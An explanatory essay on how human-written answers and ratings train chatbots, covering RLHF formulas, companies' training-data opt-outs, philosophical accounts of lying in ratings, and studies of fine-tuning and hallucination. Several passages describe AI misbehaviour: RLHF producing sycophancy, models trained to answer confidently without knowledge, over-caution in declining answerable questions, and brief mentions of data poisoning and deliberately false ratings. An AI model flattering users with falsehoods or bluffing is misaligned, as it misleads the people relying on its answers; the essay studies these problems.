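# Honesty in the answers and ratings that train chatbots, and whether users owe a model the truth

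## How people's answers and ratings reach a model

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Companies train these models partly on material from people: published text, answers from paid writers, ratings of the model's answers, and users' conversations with the finished product. Here, *input* means all of this material.

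People can give honest input, give false input, or withhold input. False input is an answer, rating or text that a person believes to be wrong but supplies as if it were right. Withholding means keeping truthful material out of training without supplying anything false in its place. Whether users owe a model the truth depends partly on what happens to their input, which varies a good deal with the route it takes.

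Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long an opened jar of baby food keeps. Two answers appear side by side, and the user has to choose one by clicking the button under it. Answer A is confident, pleasant and false: the food keeps for two weeks in the fridge, so there is no need to waste any. Answer B is correct but less pleasing: the usual limit is one to three days in the fridge, depending on the ingredients, and the leftovers should be thrown away if the spoon went from the baby's mouth back into the jar.

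### The routes into training

Published text is by far the largest source of training data. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train the model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in that text. Meta says it trains its models on trillions of tokens, including public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Pretraining gives the model its command of language and most of its information about the world. The text might include a forum post wrongly claiming that baby food keeps for two weeks, written by someone who had never heard of chatbots. That post and each page with the right figure all shift the model's predictions a little.

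Demonstrations are answers that people write for a model to imitate. The model trains on them by next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but on a far smaller set of questions paired with good answers. A model fresh from pretraining may continue a question with more questions, because text on the web often does; after training on demonstrations, it answers. A paid writer who composes answer B teaches the model something about baby food and about manner, such as when to hedge. Users' chats can also contribute to demonstrations. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers at Google assess a sample of Gemini conversations and suggest better responses, which Google uses to improve later ones.

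In paid comparisons, a contractor reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one under the company's criteria. The company uses this rating to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, rather than training the chatbot to copy the chosen answer.

Users also rate answers, unpaid and usually while doing something else. Choosing between two answers shown side by side gives a direct comparison, while a thumbs-down on a single answer is less informative because it doesn't show what would have been better. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, describe how OpenAI combined users' reports of non-factual ChatGPT answers with additional labelled comparisons to train reward models, which made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to make things up.

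Developers can also use conversations that users haven't rated. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves "by further training on the conversations people have with it, unless you opt out". A developer could use a chat as training text, as a realistic question to put to paid raters, or as an implicit rating when the user comes back to complain. If the parent types "we kept ours for two weeks and he was fine", that remark is input too, whether or not the parent thought of it that way.

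### From ratings to behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the procedure by which ratings change what a chatbot writes. Today's chatbots inherited it largely from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 reworking of its earlier model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked outputs for that project, and raters ended up preferring the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The recipe has three steps:

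1. Train the pretrained model on demonstrations. The result is the reference model.
2. Collect comparisons between answers and fit a reward model to them.
3. Let the chatbot write answers, score each with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

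P(A ≻ B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Here x is the user's question, A and B are the two answers, and P(A ≻ B | x) is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. The reward r(x, A) is the number that the reward model assigns to answer A as a reply to x, and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so equal rewards predict an even split. If 70 of 100 raters choose A, the pleasant falsehood about baby food, then A's reward must exceed B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to fit their choices.

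The formula gives higher rewards to the answers raters chose, whatever their reasons, and has no term for truth. The reward model is a neural network that also scores answers no human has rated, so votes about one jar of baby food can change the scores of other short, confident answers on other subjects.

In the third step the developer looks for the chatbot with the highest average reward after subtracting the penalty. The ideal solution has a simple form:

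π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The symbol y stands for any possible answer. π*(y | x) is the probability that the trained chatbot gives answer y to question x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model. β is a positive number that the developer sets. The larger it is, the closer the chatbot stays to the reference model and the less the reward affects its answers. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

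If the raters split 70–30 for A and the reference model was equally likely to give A or B, then with β = 1 the trained chatbot gives A in 70 per cent of the cases where it gives one of the two, matching the raters. With β = 0.5 the figure is 84 per cent, and with β = 0.1 it is above 99.9. A moderate majority among raters can therefore lead the chatbot to choose the majority's answer over the other almost every time. The same happens with B if most raters pick B. Real training only approximates the formula, because the reward model makes errors and developers stop well before the optimum, but the effect is in the same direction. It is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth.

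Developers have added several techniques since 2022. Direct preference optimisation, from 2023, uses the second formula to train the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses a written list of principles to guide training and the judging of outputs; Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* gives the example of preferring whichever response most respects everyone's privacy. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly take the reward from a program that checks whether the answer is right. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* and Meta's account of its training data both list synthetic data, which models generate, among their sources. These changes probably reduce the share of training that relies on human ratings. The reduction is smallest for questions like the one about baby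 food, where no program can check the answer and a person or another model has to judge it.

### What users click

Cooper and Zafiroglu, of the Australian National University, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, recruiting them through forums, social media and the paid-survey site Prolific. Respondents could report several forms of feedback. The most common was the thumbs rating, which 76.0 per cent had used, while 62.9 per cent had rated a regenerated answer against the first one and 29.0 per cent had written a comment. The respondents were early adopters, mostly young and mostly men, and Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that they do not represent any wider group. Because the researchers sought people who had given feedback, the survey can indicate which forms such people use, but not how many users give feedback.

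Users could explain that answer A might make a baby ill only in the comment box, which was the least used feedback option. People who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development or to remark on their own use of the product; social and ethical concerns came last among the listed motives. Only 11.2 per cent of them had heard anything back from OpenAI. Over three quarters of all respondents felt confident that they could evaluate a system like ChatGPT, although people often ask a chatbot something because they do not know the answer.

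The design of the buttons also limits what a rating can express. Users vote without seeing what others thought, and in the version that Cooper and Zafiroglu studied, they could not change a rating after submitting it. A parent who liked answer A on Monday and read the label on the jar on Tuesday could not take the thumbs-up back. OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use of AI* (2026) does give some guidance on using the buttons, inviting users to mark errors with a thumbs-down.

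### Defaults, opt-outs and the feedback exception

Whether users can withhold their answers and ratings from training depends a lot on their settings. The rules for individual accounts are in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's Gemini notice and Meta's transparency pages.

| Company | Does it train on consumer chats by default? | How to keep chats out | Does a thumb send the chat anyway? |
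|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, on ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use Temporary Chat | Yes, the entire conversation |
| Anthropic | The user has to choose, at sign-up or in a pop-up | Refuse in the privacy settings, or use an incognito chat | Yes, the entire conversation |
| Google | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | Turn off "Keep activity", or use a temporary chat | Yes, with the last 24 hours of chats |
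| Meta | Yes | An objection in some regions; elsewhere, deleting chats | Most users have no opt-out to override |

Anthropic's arrangement is the hardest to classify. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide whether to allow training on their chats, and after that they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. If they agree, Anthropic keeps new chats for five years; if they refuse, the period remains 30 days. Anthropic's help pages describe training as something users "choose to allow", while its privacy policy, as quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, lists users' inputs and outputs as a source "unless users opt out". The two wordings mean the same thing in practice for someone who reads the pop-up, but may not for someone who clicks through it.

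Google tells users to turn off "Keep activity" if they want to stop human review for product improvement, which suggests that the setting is on by default. Terms.Law, an automated third-party assessment from June 2026, lists saving and training as the default.

Accounts of whether users can opt out of Meta's AI training conflict because the rules differ by region. PolitiFact said plainly that users cannot opt out. Fortune (2025) reported that Europeans could opt out before Meta began training on their public posts and chatbot conversations in May 2025, and Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) had earlier named Brazil and Europe as the exceptions. Users elsewhere can delete their conversations with Meta AI, and Meta has told both its users and Axios' readers that deleted content will not be used in future training.

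Opt-outs also have limits. OpenAI's covers only new conversations, and the company may still train on sessions in its Trusted Access programmes for sensitive work such as cybersecurity. Anthropic may still use chats that it flags for safety review. Google's settings do not stop it from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

Feedback buttons are the largest exception to the setting that turns training off, and the one well-meaning users are most likely to trigger. OpenAI and Google say that feedback overrides the setting, and Anthropic lists feedback as a separate ground for using a conversation. Google's exception is the broadest because it can cover uploads and data from connected apps, and Google keeps what its reviewers see for up to three years. Users of these services therefore can't use the button to correct the model and still withhold the chat. A parent who has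 switched training off, then presses thumbs-down on answer A to warn the company about it, hands over the conversation, including anything in it about the baby.

### What the companies do not disclose

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a summary of their training data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that neither company identifies specific datasets. Both list general categories such as public information, licensed data, and data from users and human evaluators.

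The companies describe filtering in equally general terms. OpenAI says it uses "a variety of techniques" to process its data. Meta removes duplicates and "low-quality content" but doesn't define low quality. Anthropic describes how it filters or obscures sensitive data, which protects privacy but has little to do with the quality of ratings. None of these documents gives the share of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that remain after filtering, the weight of a user's rating relative to a paid rater's, or the method for handling conflicting ratings of the same answer. They also don't explain how the companies detect data poisoning, the deliberate planting of false or corrupted material to change or damage a model. Secrecy about detection has an obvious justification, since a published filter is easier to evade.

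Outside experts suggest a less flattering motive in an article that the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, excerpts on its site. They argue that technology companies deliberately play down how much their models depend on human feedback, partly to preserve the impression of an intelligent machine. The excerpts support this claim with informed opinion but no documents. Whatever the motive, the parent who clicks on answer A or answer B cannot find out whether the click trained a reward model, went into an internal quality report, or was filtered out.

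## What makes an answer or a rating honest

Whether a click on answer A or answer B is honest depends on the question the parent was asked and what the parent believed or preferred. It does not depend on what the company does with the click.

People mean several things by an honest answer or rating. Sincerity means that it matches what the person giving it believes or prefers. Accuracy means that it matches the facts. Candour means leaving out nothing that the question calls for. Competence, in the narrow sense used here, means not claiming to judge what one cannot.

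Any of these can occur alone. Suppose a company pays people to write an answer to the question about baby food:

- A man is sure that two weeks is right because his mother kept jars that long. He writes it as if he had checked, and leaves out the warning about the spoon, which he half remembers, to keep the answer short. He is sincere about the two weeks and fails on everything else.
- A saboteur also believes in two weeks, so she types "one to three days" to spoil the data, and poses as a nurse. Her answer is accurate by accident. She too says nothing about the spoon, which she knows matters.
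- A writer who knows nothing about baby food invents a figure for every ingredient, for the fridge and for a jar that the spoon has been back into. He covers everything the question calls for, but he has made it all up.
- A food-safety inspector who knows the right figure writes "two weeks" for a bet and skips the spoon. She claims no expertise that she lacks, which is the only thing to be said for her answer.

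An honest answer or rating, then, is one whose giver interprets the question in good faith, answers it sincerely, leaves out nothing it calls for, and claims no more competence than they have. The developer hopes such input will be accurate, but honesty doesn't strictly require accuracy, because a careful person can be wrong.

### Honest, truthful and undeluded

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate honesty from accuracy for machines, using three definitions that fit people just as well. For every statement S:

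- Truthful: if the speaker states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the speaker states S, then the speaker believes S.
- Undeluded: if the speaker believes S, then S is true.

An honest and undeluded speaker is therefore truthful. The man who trusts his mother's habits is honest about the two weeks but deluded. The saboteur is both deluded and dishonest, so what she says happens to be true.

Evans and colleagues prefer to hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty. They give two reasons: it is unclear what a model believes, if anything, and a rule that checked only for honesty could reward a model for coming to believe convenient falsehoods. The first reason mostly doesn't apply to people, who have beliefs and can report them. A strict standard of truthfulness would also blame a parent who relied on an out-of-date leaflet. In practice, Evans and colleagues propose a standard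 against negligent falsehoods, which are statements that the speaker could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be false. This standard suits people better. A parent who vouches for answer A without reading the label on the jar in her hand is sincere but negligent.

As Evans and colleagues acknowledge, a system that states nothing trivially satisfies the formula for honesty. So does a person who never rates anything. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, close this gap for models by also requiring candour. A model earns credit on a question if it knows the answer and gives it, or doesn't know and says so. It earns nothing for bluffing or for refusing a question it could have answered. Because they cannot observe what a model knows, they infer it from how often the model answers correctly, so their measure of honesty still depends on accuracy.

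### What each kind of input claims

A contractor who writes a demonstration may be stating what they believe, for example that the food keeps for one to three days. Often, though, they are writing what someone else would say. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), gives sample prompts that call for a reply from Marv, a reluctant and sarcastic chatbot, or from an enlightened Buddha. A contractor who writes Marv's lines isn't claiming to be sarcastic. But Marv is next asked when the first aeroplane flew, and the date should be right whatever the tone.

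A script can fairly be judged honest if its writer believes the words will be true and fitting when the model produces them for a user. "I gave this to my own daughter" may be true of the contractor writing it, but it is false coming from a chatbot. The contractor can honestly write "I'm an AI and can't smell the jar", even though it is false of the contractor, because it will be true of the chatbot.

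Published text and conversation need less adjustment. Someone who writes a forum post is addressing the forum's readers, so the post is honest or dishonest towards them, even if a company later trains on it.

A thumbs-up is much vaguer. It might mean "this is true", "this was useful to me" or "I enjoyed this", and a parent could sincerely mean the last while doubting the first. Philosophers have had the same trouble with the "like" on social media. McDonald, in *Please Like This Paper*, rejects the idea that a like asserts "I like this", because people like posts about bereavements without being pleased by them, and nobody argues about whether a like was truthful, as they do about posts. She concludes that a like has no stable content and works more as a nod or a smile does, showing that someone has seen the post and making its author feel well regarded. Judges in a Zurich defamation case,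 however, treated a like as endorsement of the post.

McDonald's account doesn't fit chatbot ratings well, because a rating sent privately to a company doesn't build a tie with a friend, and it has a practical use that the company has announced. When a company asks users to mark errors with a thumbs-down, as OpenAI does, the thumbs-down has a more definite meaning than the thumbs-up.

An article in The Philosophers' Magazine treats likes and retweets as acts of amplification. This account may fit a thumbs-up better, since one that is used in training tends to produce more answers of the same sort. On that reading, the parent's thumbs-up would be closer to a request for more answers like this one than to a report, and it would be sincere if they do want more.

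### How the instruction changes the honest rating

Users asked to choose between two answers often aren't told what standard to use, though the choice seems more definite than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Google asks users of AI Studio, its tool for building with Gemini, which of two responses they prefer, and says the votes help it understand which outputs users find most helpful. But a tired parent may prefer one answer and, on reflection, find the other more helpful.

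Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that a rater can play. In "extension", raters answer as the system's designers would. In "evidence", they supply independent information about the facts or about what the community thinks. In "authority", they help decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the wider public. The wording of a question can push a rater towards one role or another.

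Take a rater who knows that B is correct and also knows that most parents would rather read A. The following questions adapt Coyne's examples:

| Question put to the rater | Role | Honest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer best fits company policy? (The policy favours short, reassuring answers.) | Extension | A |
| Given what you know, which answer is true? | Evidence about facts | B |
| Which answer would most people prefer? | Evidence about the community | A |
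| Which answer should the chatbot be able to give? | Authority | Whichever the rater thinks it should give, presumably B |

A rater can therefore honestly choose an answer she believes is false, as long as nobody asked her which answer was true. She hasn't misreported anything, though her choice may still do harm if the company trains on it.

Companies have assigned these roles differently. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants for the rating work partly by how well they agreed with the researchers' own rankings. In work from the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. A contractor whose opinions differed from the researchers' would have had reason to set them aside when working for OpenAI but use them when working for Anthropic.

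OpenAI's written instruction was less clear than its screening. OpenAI told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this leaves open whether to apply company policy, community standards or one's own judgement, and he suspects that such instructions partly explain why raters so often disagree. When an instruction is this vague, two people with the same beliefs can honestly give opposite ratings. But a rater acts in bad faith by choosing whichever reading of the instruction favours the answer they already wanted to win.

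### Lying, deceiving and withholding

Philosophers do not agree on a definition of lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seventeen proposed definitions. The traditional one has four conditions: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

A true statement can still be a lie. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner thinks his comrade is hiding with cousins, but tells his interrogators to look in the cemetery, where the comrade happens to be. The prisoner has lied, and so has the saboteur who typed the right figure for the baby food by accident, if she meant the company to believe it.

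On the traditional definition, by contrast, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something false, so a failed attempt doesn't count. A true statement can deceive. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, although she had a date with him the night before.

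Withholding an answer or a rating leaves the company ignorant rather than mistaken. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted preventing someone from gaining a true belief as a kind of deception. Critics reply that this is not deception, because the person has acquired no false belief. The critics' usage is more helpful here because it distinguishes a user who gives nothing from one who gives something false.

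These definitions give a rough scale of acts, running from honest input to false input.

| Act | What the parent does | Lie or deception? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest input | Marks A down and comments that the limit is one to three days | Neither |
| Silence | Closes the window without rating | Normally neither |
| Opting out | Turns off training | Neither |
| Omission | Praises A's friendly tone in a comment and doesn't mention that the figure is wrong | No lie; deception if the parent means to mislead and succeeds |
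| Misleading truth | Writes "we kept ours for two weeks and he was fine", leaving out that the jar was in the freezer | No lie; deception if it works as intended |
| False input | Asked which answer is correct, picks A while believing B | A lie if the parent means people at the company to believe it |

Opting out is the most open form of withholding, since the company can see from the setting that the user is holding something back. Silence is less clear, because a company might take the absence of complaints for satisfaction, and a user who knows this and relies on it comes close to deceiving by omission. But silence amounts to a statement only where people have a convention that it does, and chatbot users have no such convention with the companies. By contrast, a Californian court found a prospective juror, Eric Luis Meza, guilty of perjury because he had kept quiet and not raised his hand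 in response to questions, and the court took his silence as a negative answer.

Whether an omission is honest depends on the question. The parent who praised A's tone answered in full if the company asked only about tone, but left out the thing that mattered most if the company asked for general comments on the answer.

### Whether a rating can be a lie

A click can be a statement if convention gives it a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts a nod in reply to a question as a statement, and a click below "Which answer is correct?" is one in the same way. A bare thumbs-up is less clearly a statement. If it has no stable content, it expresses nothing definite for the user to disbelieve. If it means "more like this", it resembles a command, which cannot be a lie on the traditional definition.

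The addressee requirement causes more difficulty. Under the traditional definition, one can't lie to a robot, but one can lie to people through a machine, as a bank customer does by entering false answers at a cash machine. Ratings often resemble that case, because staff at the company rely on them. But a user who expects no person to form a belief from the click, and only wants to push the reward model's scores in the wrong direction, has given false input without lying. Some philosophers reject the addressee requirement and hold that people can lie to animals and robots, though whether that would be wrong is a separate question.

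A paid rater who clicks at random to finish early doesn't fit the traditional definition of lying either. He hasn't read A or B, so he doesn't believe that the one he picked is worse. Fallis's *Lying and Deception* (2010) discusses a relevant dispute over whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson thinks it doesn't. He holds that a liar guarantees the truth of something false that he doesn't believe, though Carson was prepared to drop the requirement that it be false. A paid rater plausibly gives such a guarantee, while a volunteer who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down probably doesn't. Whether or not the random click is a lie, it is false input, because it passes for a judgement the rater knows he never made.

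### Hard cases

A user who role-plays as a pirate or a Victorian nanny says things she believes are false, but she isn't lying, because she doesn't intend anyone to believe them. Her input is honest as long as the conversation shows that it is fiction. A developer who later takes the nanny's feeding advice out of context and trains a model on it as fact is responsible for that error.

Suppose instead that a parent invents a name and a home town to protect the family's privacy. These statements are false, and the parent may well want the company to believe them. Under some definitions, they would still not be lies. Kant, for example, denied that a robber's victim lies when he says he has no money, because the robber has no right to the truth. But a company that offers a service is hardly comparable to a robber, and critics find such definitions too lenient. It seems better to admit that the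 persona is false input and ask what depends on it. A false town doesn't affect how long the jar keeps, but saying that a four-month-old is two years old could change the advice, and with it the meaning of any rating the parent gives.

A tester might ask, "Why does opened baby food keep for two weeks?" to see whether the chatbot corrects the premise. A question can't be a lie on the traditional definition because it isn't a statement, though it can still deceive. Trick questions are also a normal part of training material. One of the InstructGPT sample prompts, for example, describes a bot that should answer "Unknown" to nonsense or trickery. If the chatbot accepts the false premise and the tester marks the answer down, the exchange as a whole is honest. A thumbs-up would endorse the falsehood, unless the user had asked for fiction.

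Sarcasm works when the audience can recognise it, but a rating button can't convey tone. The Conversation observed that an up-vote on social media can express anything from sympathy to disgust, and that the context seldom shows which. A parent who gives answer A a sarcastic thumbs-up isn't lying, because they don't intend anyone to take it as praise. But if they know that the company simply counts thumbs, they also know it will record approval they don't feel, so the rating is false input unless a comment explains the sarcasm.

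Exaggeration is harder to classify. Suppose a user thinks an answer deserves four out of ten but rates it one so that somebody will notice the complaint. The user sincerely thinks the answer is poor but overstates how poor. Carson argues that when hardened negotiators routinely misstate their limits to each other, and both sides expect it, neither guarantees the truth of "that is the highest I can go". If a company expected inflated complaints and discounted them, a one might likewise come to mean a four. Without such a shared expectation, the score is false input, three points too low, whatever the user might gain from it.

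Last, suppose a heart surgeon rates the two answers about baby food. If the company asks which one she prefers, she can answer like anyone else. If it asks her as a medical expert which one is correct, and she has never studied food storage, a confident verdict fails on competence even if she picks B. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin goes further, holding that people lie when they assert something without qualification and have no view on whether it is true. The surgeon can avoid the problem by skipping the question or saying that she is guessing. If the interface has only two buttons and no "don't know", she can only skip, unless she is told to give her best guess, in which case a guess is honest.

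## When training on honest answers makes a model honest

A model can imitate honest people and still state falsehoods. Training on demonstrations teaches a model to reproduce the words of an answer, but the writer was honest because those words matched the writer's experience and knowledge. A chatbot has no such experience and knows different things, so the same words can be false or unfounded when it produces them. In other cases the words are true and well founded for the chatbot too, but it would have produced them anyway, so training on them changes little.

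### True for the writer, false for the chatbot

"I had pasta last night" is an honest answer from someone who had pasta, but it is false when a chatbot says it. Next-token prediction can't distinguish the two cases because the training text doesn't include the meal that made the sentence true.

In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) measured how often such lines appeared in the dialogue data that developers used at the time. They took about 100 two-turn exchanges from each of nine sources and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The workers rated from one to five whether a machine could truthfully make the second remark. Some imagined a humanoid robot and others a chatbot from 2027, which made only a small difference. After discarding surveys that failed attention checks, the researchers had ratings for 880 exchanges, with about four raters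 each. They counted a remark as possible for a machine if its mean and median ratings were both at least three.

| Source of the remarks | Share that raters judged impossible for a machine |
|---|---|
| Bookings and similar tasks | Almost none |
| Persuading someone to donate, or listening sympathetically | About 10% |
| Conversation based on a Wikipedia article | About 14% |
| Reddit | About 20% |
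| Paid workers getting to know each other in assigned roles | About 30% |
| Blender, a chatbot trained on similar conversations | About a third |
| The one-sentence descriptions that define those assigned roles | About half |

The Reddit figure is the most relevant to honest input, since most people posting there were presumably speaking for themselves. The paid workers were playing characters, so their remarks about a daughter or a favourite film may not have been true of anyone. Blender's rate is close to that of the chattier sources it imitated, as expected, although the survey wasn't a controlled test of what Blender learned from each source. The percentages are rough, since raters' explanations for low scores were unclear in 80 of 215 cases.

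Telling a model that it is a machine only partly solved the problem. Gros and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt describing it as an AI assistant and had it reply to remarks that had previously received poorly rated answers. Raters still judged about 17 per cent of the largest model's replies impossible, and they found no difference between models with about one billion and 175 billion parameters.

They recommend collecting data for a non-human speaker from the start. People who write sample dialogue should know that they are writing a machine's lines, and raters should judge whether a reply is friendly for an AI chatbot, since they will otherwise picture a person. Contractors can follow this advice, but people posting on forums can't, because they are talking to one another. That probably matters less than it seems, because pretraining teaches a model to continue many people's text, including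 forum posts, and the model learns who is speaking when the chatbot says "I" mainly from demonstrations.

### When the writer knows more or less than the model

Leaving a contractor's personal details out of her answers doesn't solve a harder problem, which is that the model may not know what she knows. Suppose she correctly answers a question from her own knowledge. If the model learned the same fact in pretraining, her answer trains it to say what it knows, but if it didn't, her answer may train it to answer confidently when it doesn't know.

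John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he described a model as having a store of facts from pretraining, which fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) teaches it how to use. His examples came from Star Wars. If the model already knows that Star Wars is science fiction, a demonstration that says so teaches it to answer correctly. If it has never come across the film *Solo*, a demonstration naming *Solo* as the spin-off about Han Solo teaches it to give a title even when it doesn't know one. In both cases, the demonstration is true and its writer is sincere.

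The model may also have information that the contractor lacks. Schulman warned that training on incorrect answers can lead a model to withhold information it has. A contractor's honest "I don't know" should have a similar effect when the model has the answer, since it trains the model to claim ignorance. The contractor usually can't tell when this is the case, because nobody has shown her what information the model has.

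Schulman expected the same problem when one model writes the training data for another. A small model trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers would learn to sound as confident without having all of ChatGPT's information, so it would make things up more often.

As a remedy, Schulman proposed combining two kinds of training. Demonstrations would show the model how to express doubt, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake, and reinforcement learning would then teach it when to do so. For example, a scoring rule could give one point for a right answer, take away three for a wrong one, and give nothing for "I don't know". If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than 0.75. A model trained to maximise its score should therefore admit ignorance below that level. Schulman said the reward models OpenAI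 was using didn't supply this signal well, because they predicted which of two answers was better without effectively measuring how much better. Raters also often lacked the information to check a claim.

### Testing the argument

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the part of Schulman's argument about facts that are new to the model. They used Google's PaLM 2-S model and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples and sampled 17 answers with each set. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in the 170 attempts.

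They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, all of them true, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done little harm, mostly because the model hadn't learned them yet. With longer training it learned them, and its answers to other questions got worse. When the dataset contained only unknown facts, the model's accuracy on the test questions it had known best fell from 95.6 per cent at the best stopping point to 55.8 per cent after 50 passes.

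A linear equation fitted the results closely:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Accuracy is in percentage points. K is the number of known facts the model has learned to reproduce in training, divided by the size of the dataset, and U is the same fraction for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact thus lowered accuracy by roughly as much as learning a known one raised it. The pattern also held, with smaller effects, for kinds of question absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for Schulman's explanation. If training on where places are worsens answers about who founded companies, the model has plausibly learned a general habit of answering without grounds.

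A follow-up casts doubt on that explanation. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer open models, training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts held out of training peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. It didn't fall when the training data contained only known facts.

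To find the cause, the researchers invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had plausible names, like "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. Training on a million plausible names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million codes cut it by no more than 4. The two losses should have been equal if the model were simply learning to assert things it had no basis for. With 10,000 invented places, the loss grew steadily as the names became more like real ones, from 2.1 points for codes to 10.3 for fully plausible names.

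Their explanation is that similar names share storage inside the model. They describe the effect of learning one new fact by a formula, here in simplified notation:

Δs(y, h) = η · ⟨u(y), u(a) − ū⟩ · ⟨k(new), k(h)⟩

Here Δs(y, h) is the change in the score of answer y for an old subject h, such as the score of "Greece" for Milan. The learning rate η sets the size of each training step. The vectors u represent possible answers. The answer being taught is a, and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The vectors k represent the subjects, and angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Bergadena and Milan have similar vectors, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. Training on a random code barely changes Milan's scores, because the code's vector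 has little in common with Milan's.

Both explanations could be partly right. Kaplan and colleagues measured how often the model forgot facts it had known. Schulman was also concerned with questions the model could never answer, and their test of known facts doesn't settle whether it learns to bluff on those.

They also found a remedy that doesn't change the training answers. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts, kept a frozen copy, and then penalised the model for drifting from the copy's predictions while it learned the new facts. Accuracy on the other known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. On Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions and answers, the method reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7. The damage done by an honest and accurate demonstration therefore depends a good deal on the developer's training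 method, which the demonstration's writer doesn't control.

### Fitting the answer to the model's knowledge

Developers can also change the answers in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues used a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model. When they replaced the answers about those facts with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0 to 61.8 per cent at the best stopping point, and it no longer fell with longer training. But the model answered only 58.7 per cent of the questions, so its results over the whole test went from 43 per cent right and 57 per cent wrong to about 36 per cent right, 22 per cent wrong and 41 per cent unanswered.

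Yang and colleagues, who think an honest model must be candid as well as sincere, built a more refined version. They asked a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model each of 8,000 trivia questions ten times and used the results to write the training answers. Their simplest method keeps a correct answer if the model got the question right at least once, and otherwise substitutes an apology for not knowing. A second method adds a statement of confidence to the answers it keeps, so a question the model got right nine times gets a reply beginning "I'm about 90% confident". A third, called Multisample, trains on all ten tries but replaces each wrong answer with "I don't know". A question the model got right seven times then appears seven times with an answer and three times with "I don't know".

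They measured two percentages. Prudence is how often the model said it didn't know when it couldn't answer a question, and over-caution is how often it declined a question it had previously answered correctly. Their honesty score averages prudence and 100 minus over-caution, so a model that never says it doesn't know gets 50.

| Training | Prudence | Over-caution | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
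| None | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Correct answers to every question | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 71.5 |
| None, but a prompt permits "I don't know" | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| "I don't know" where all ten tries failed | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| The same, with confidence in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
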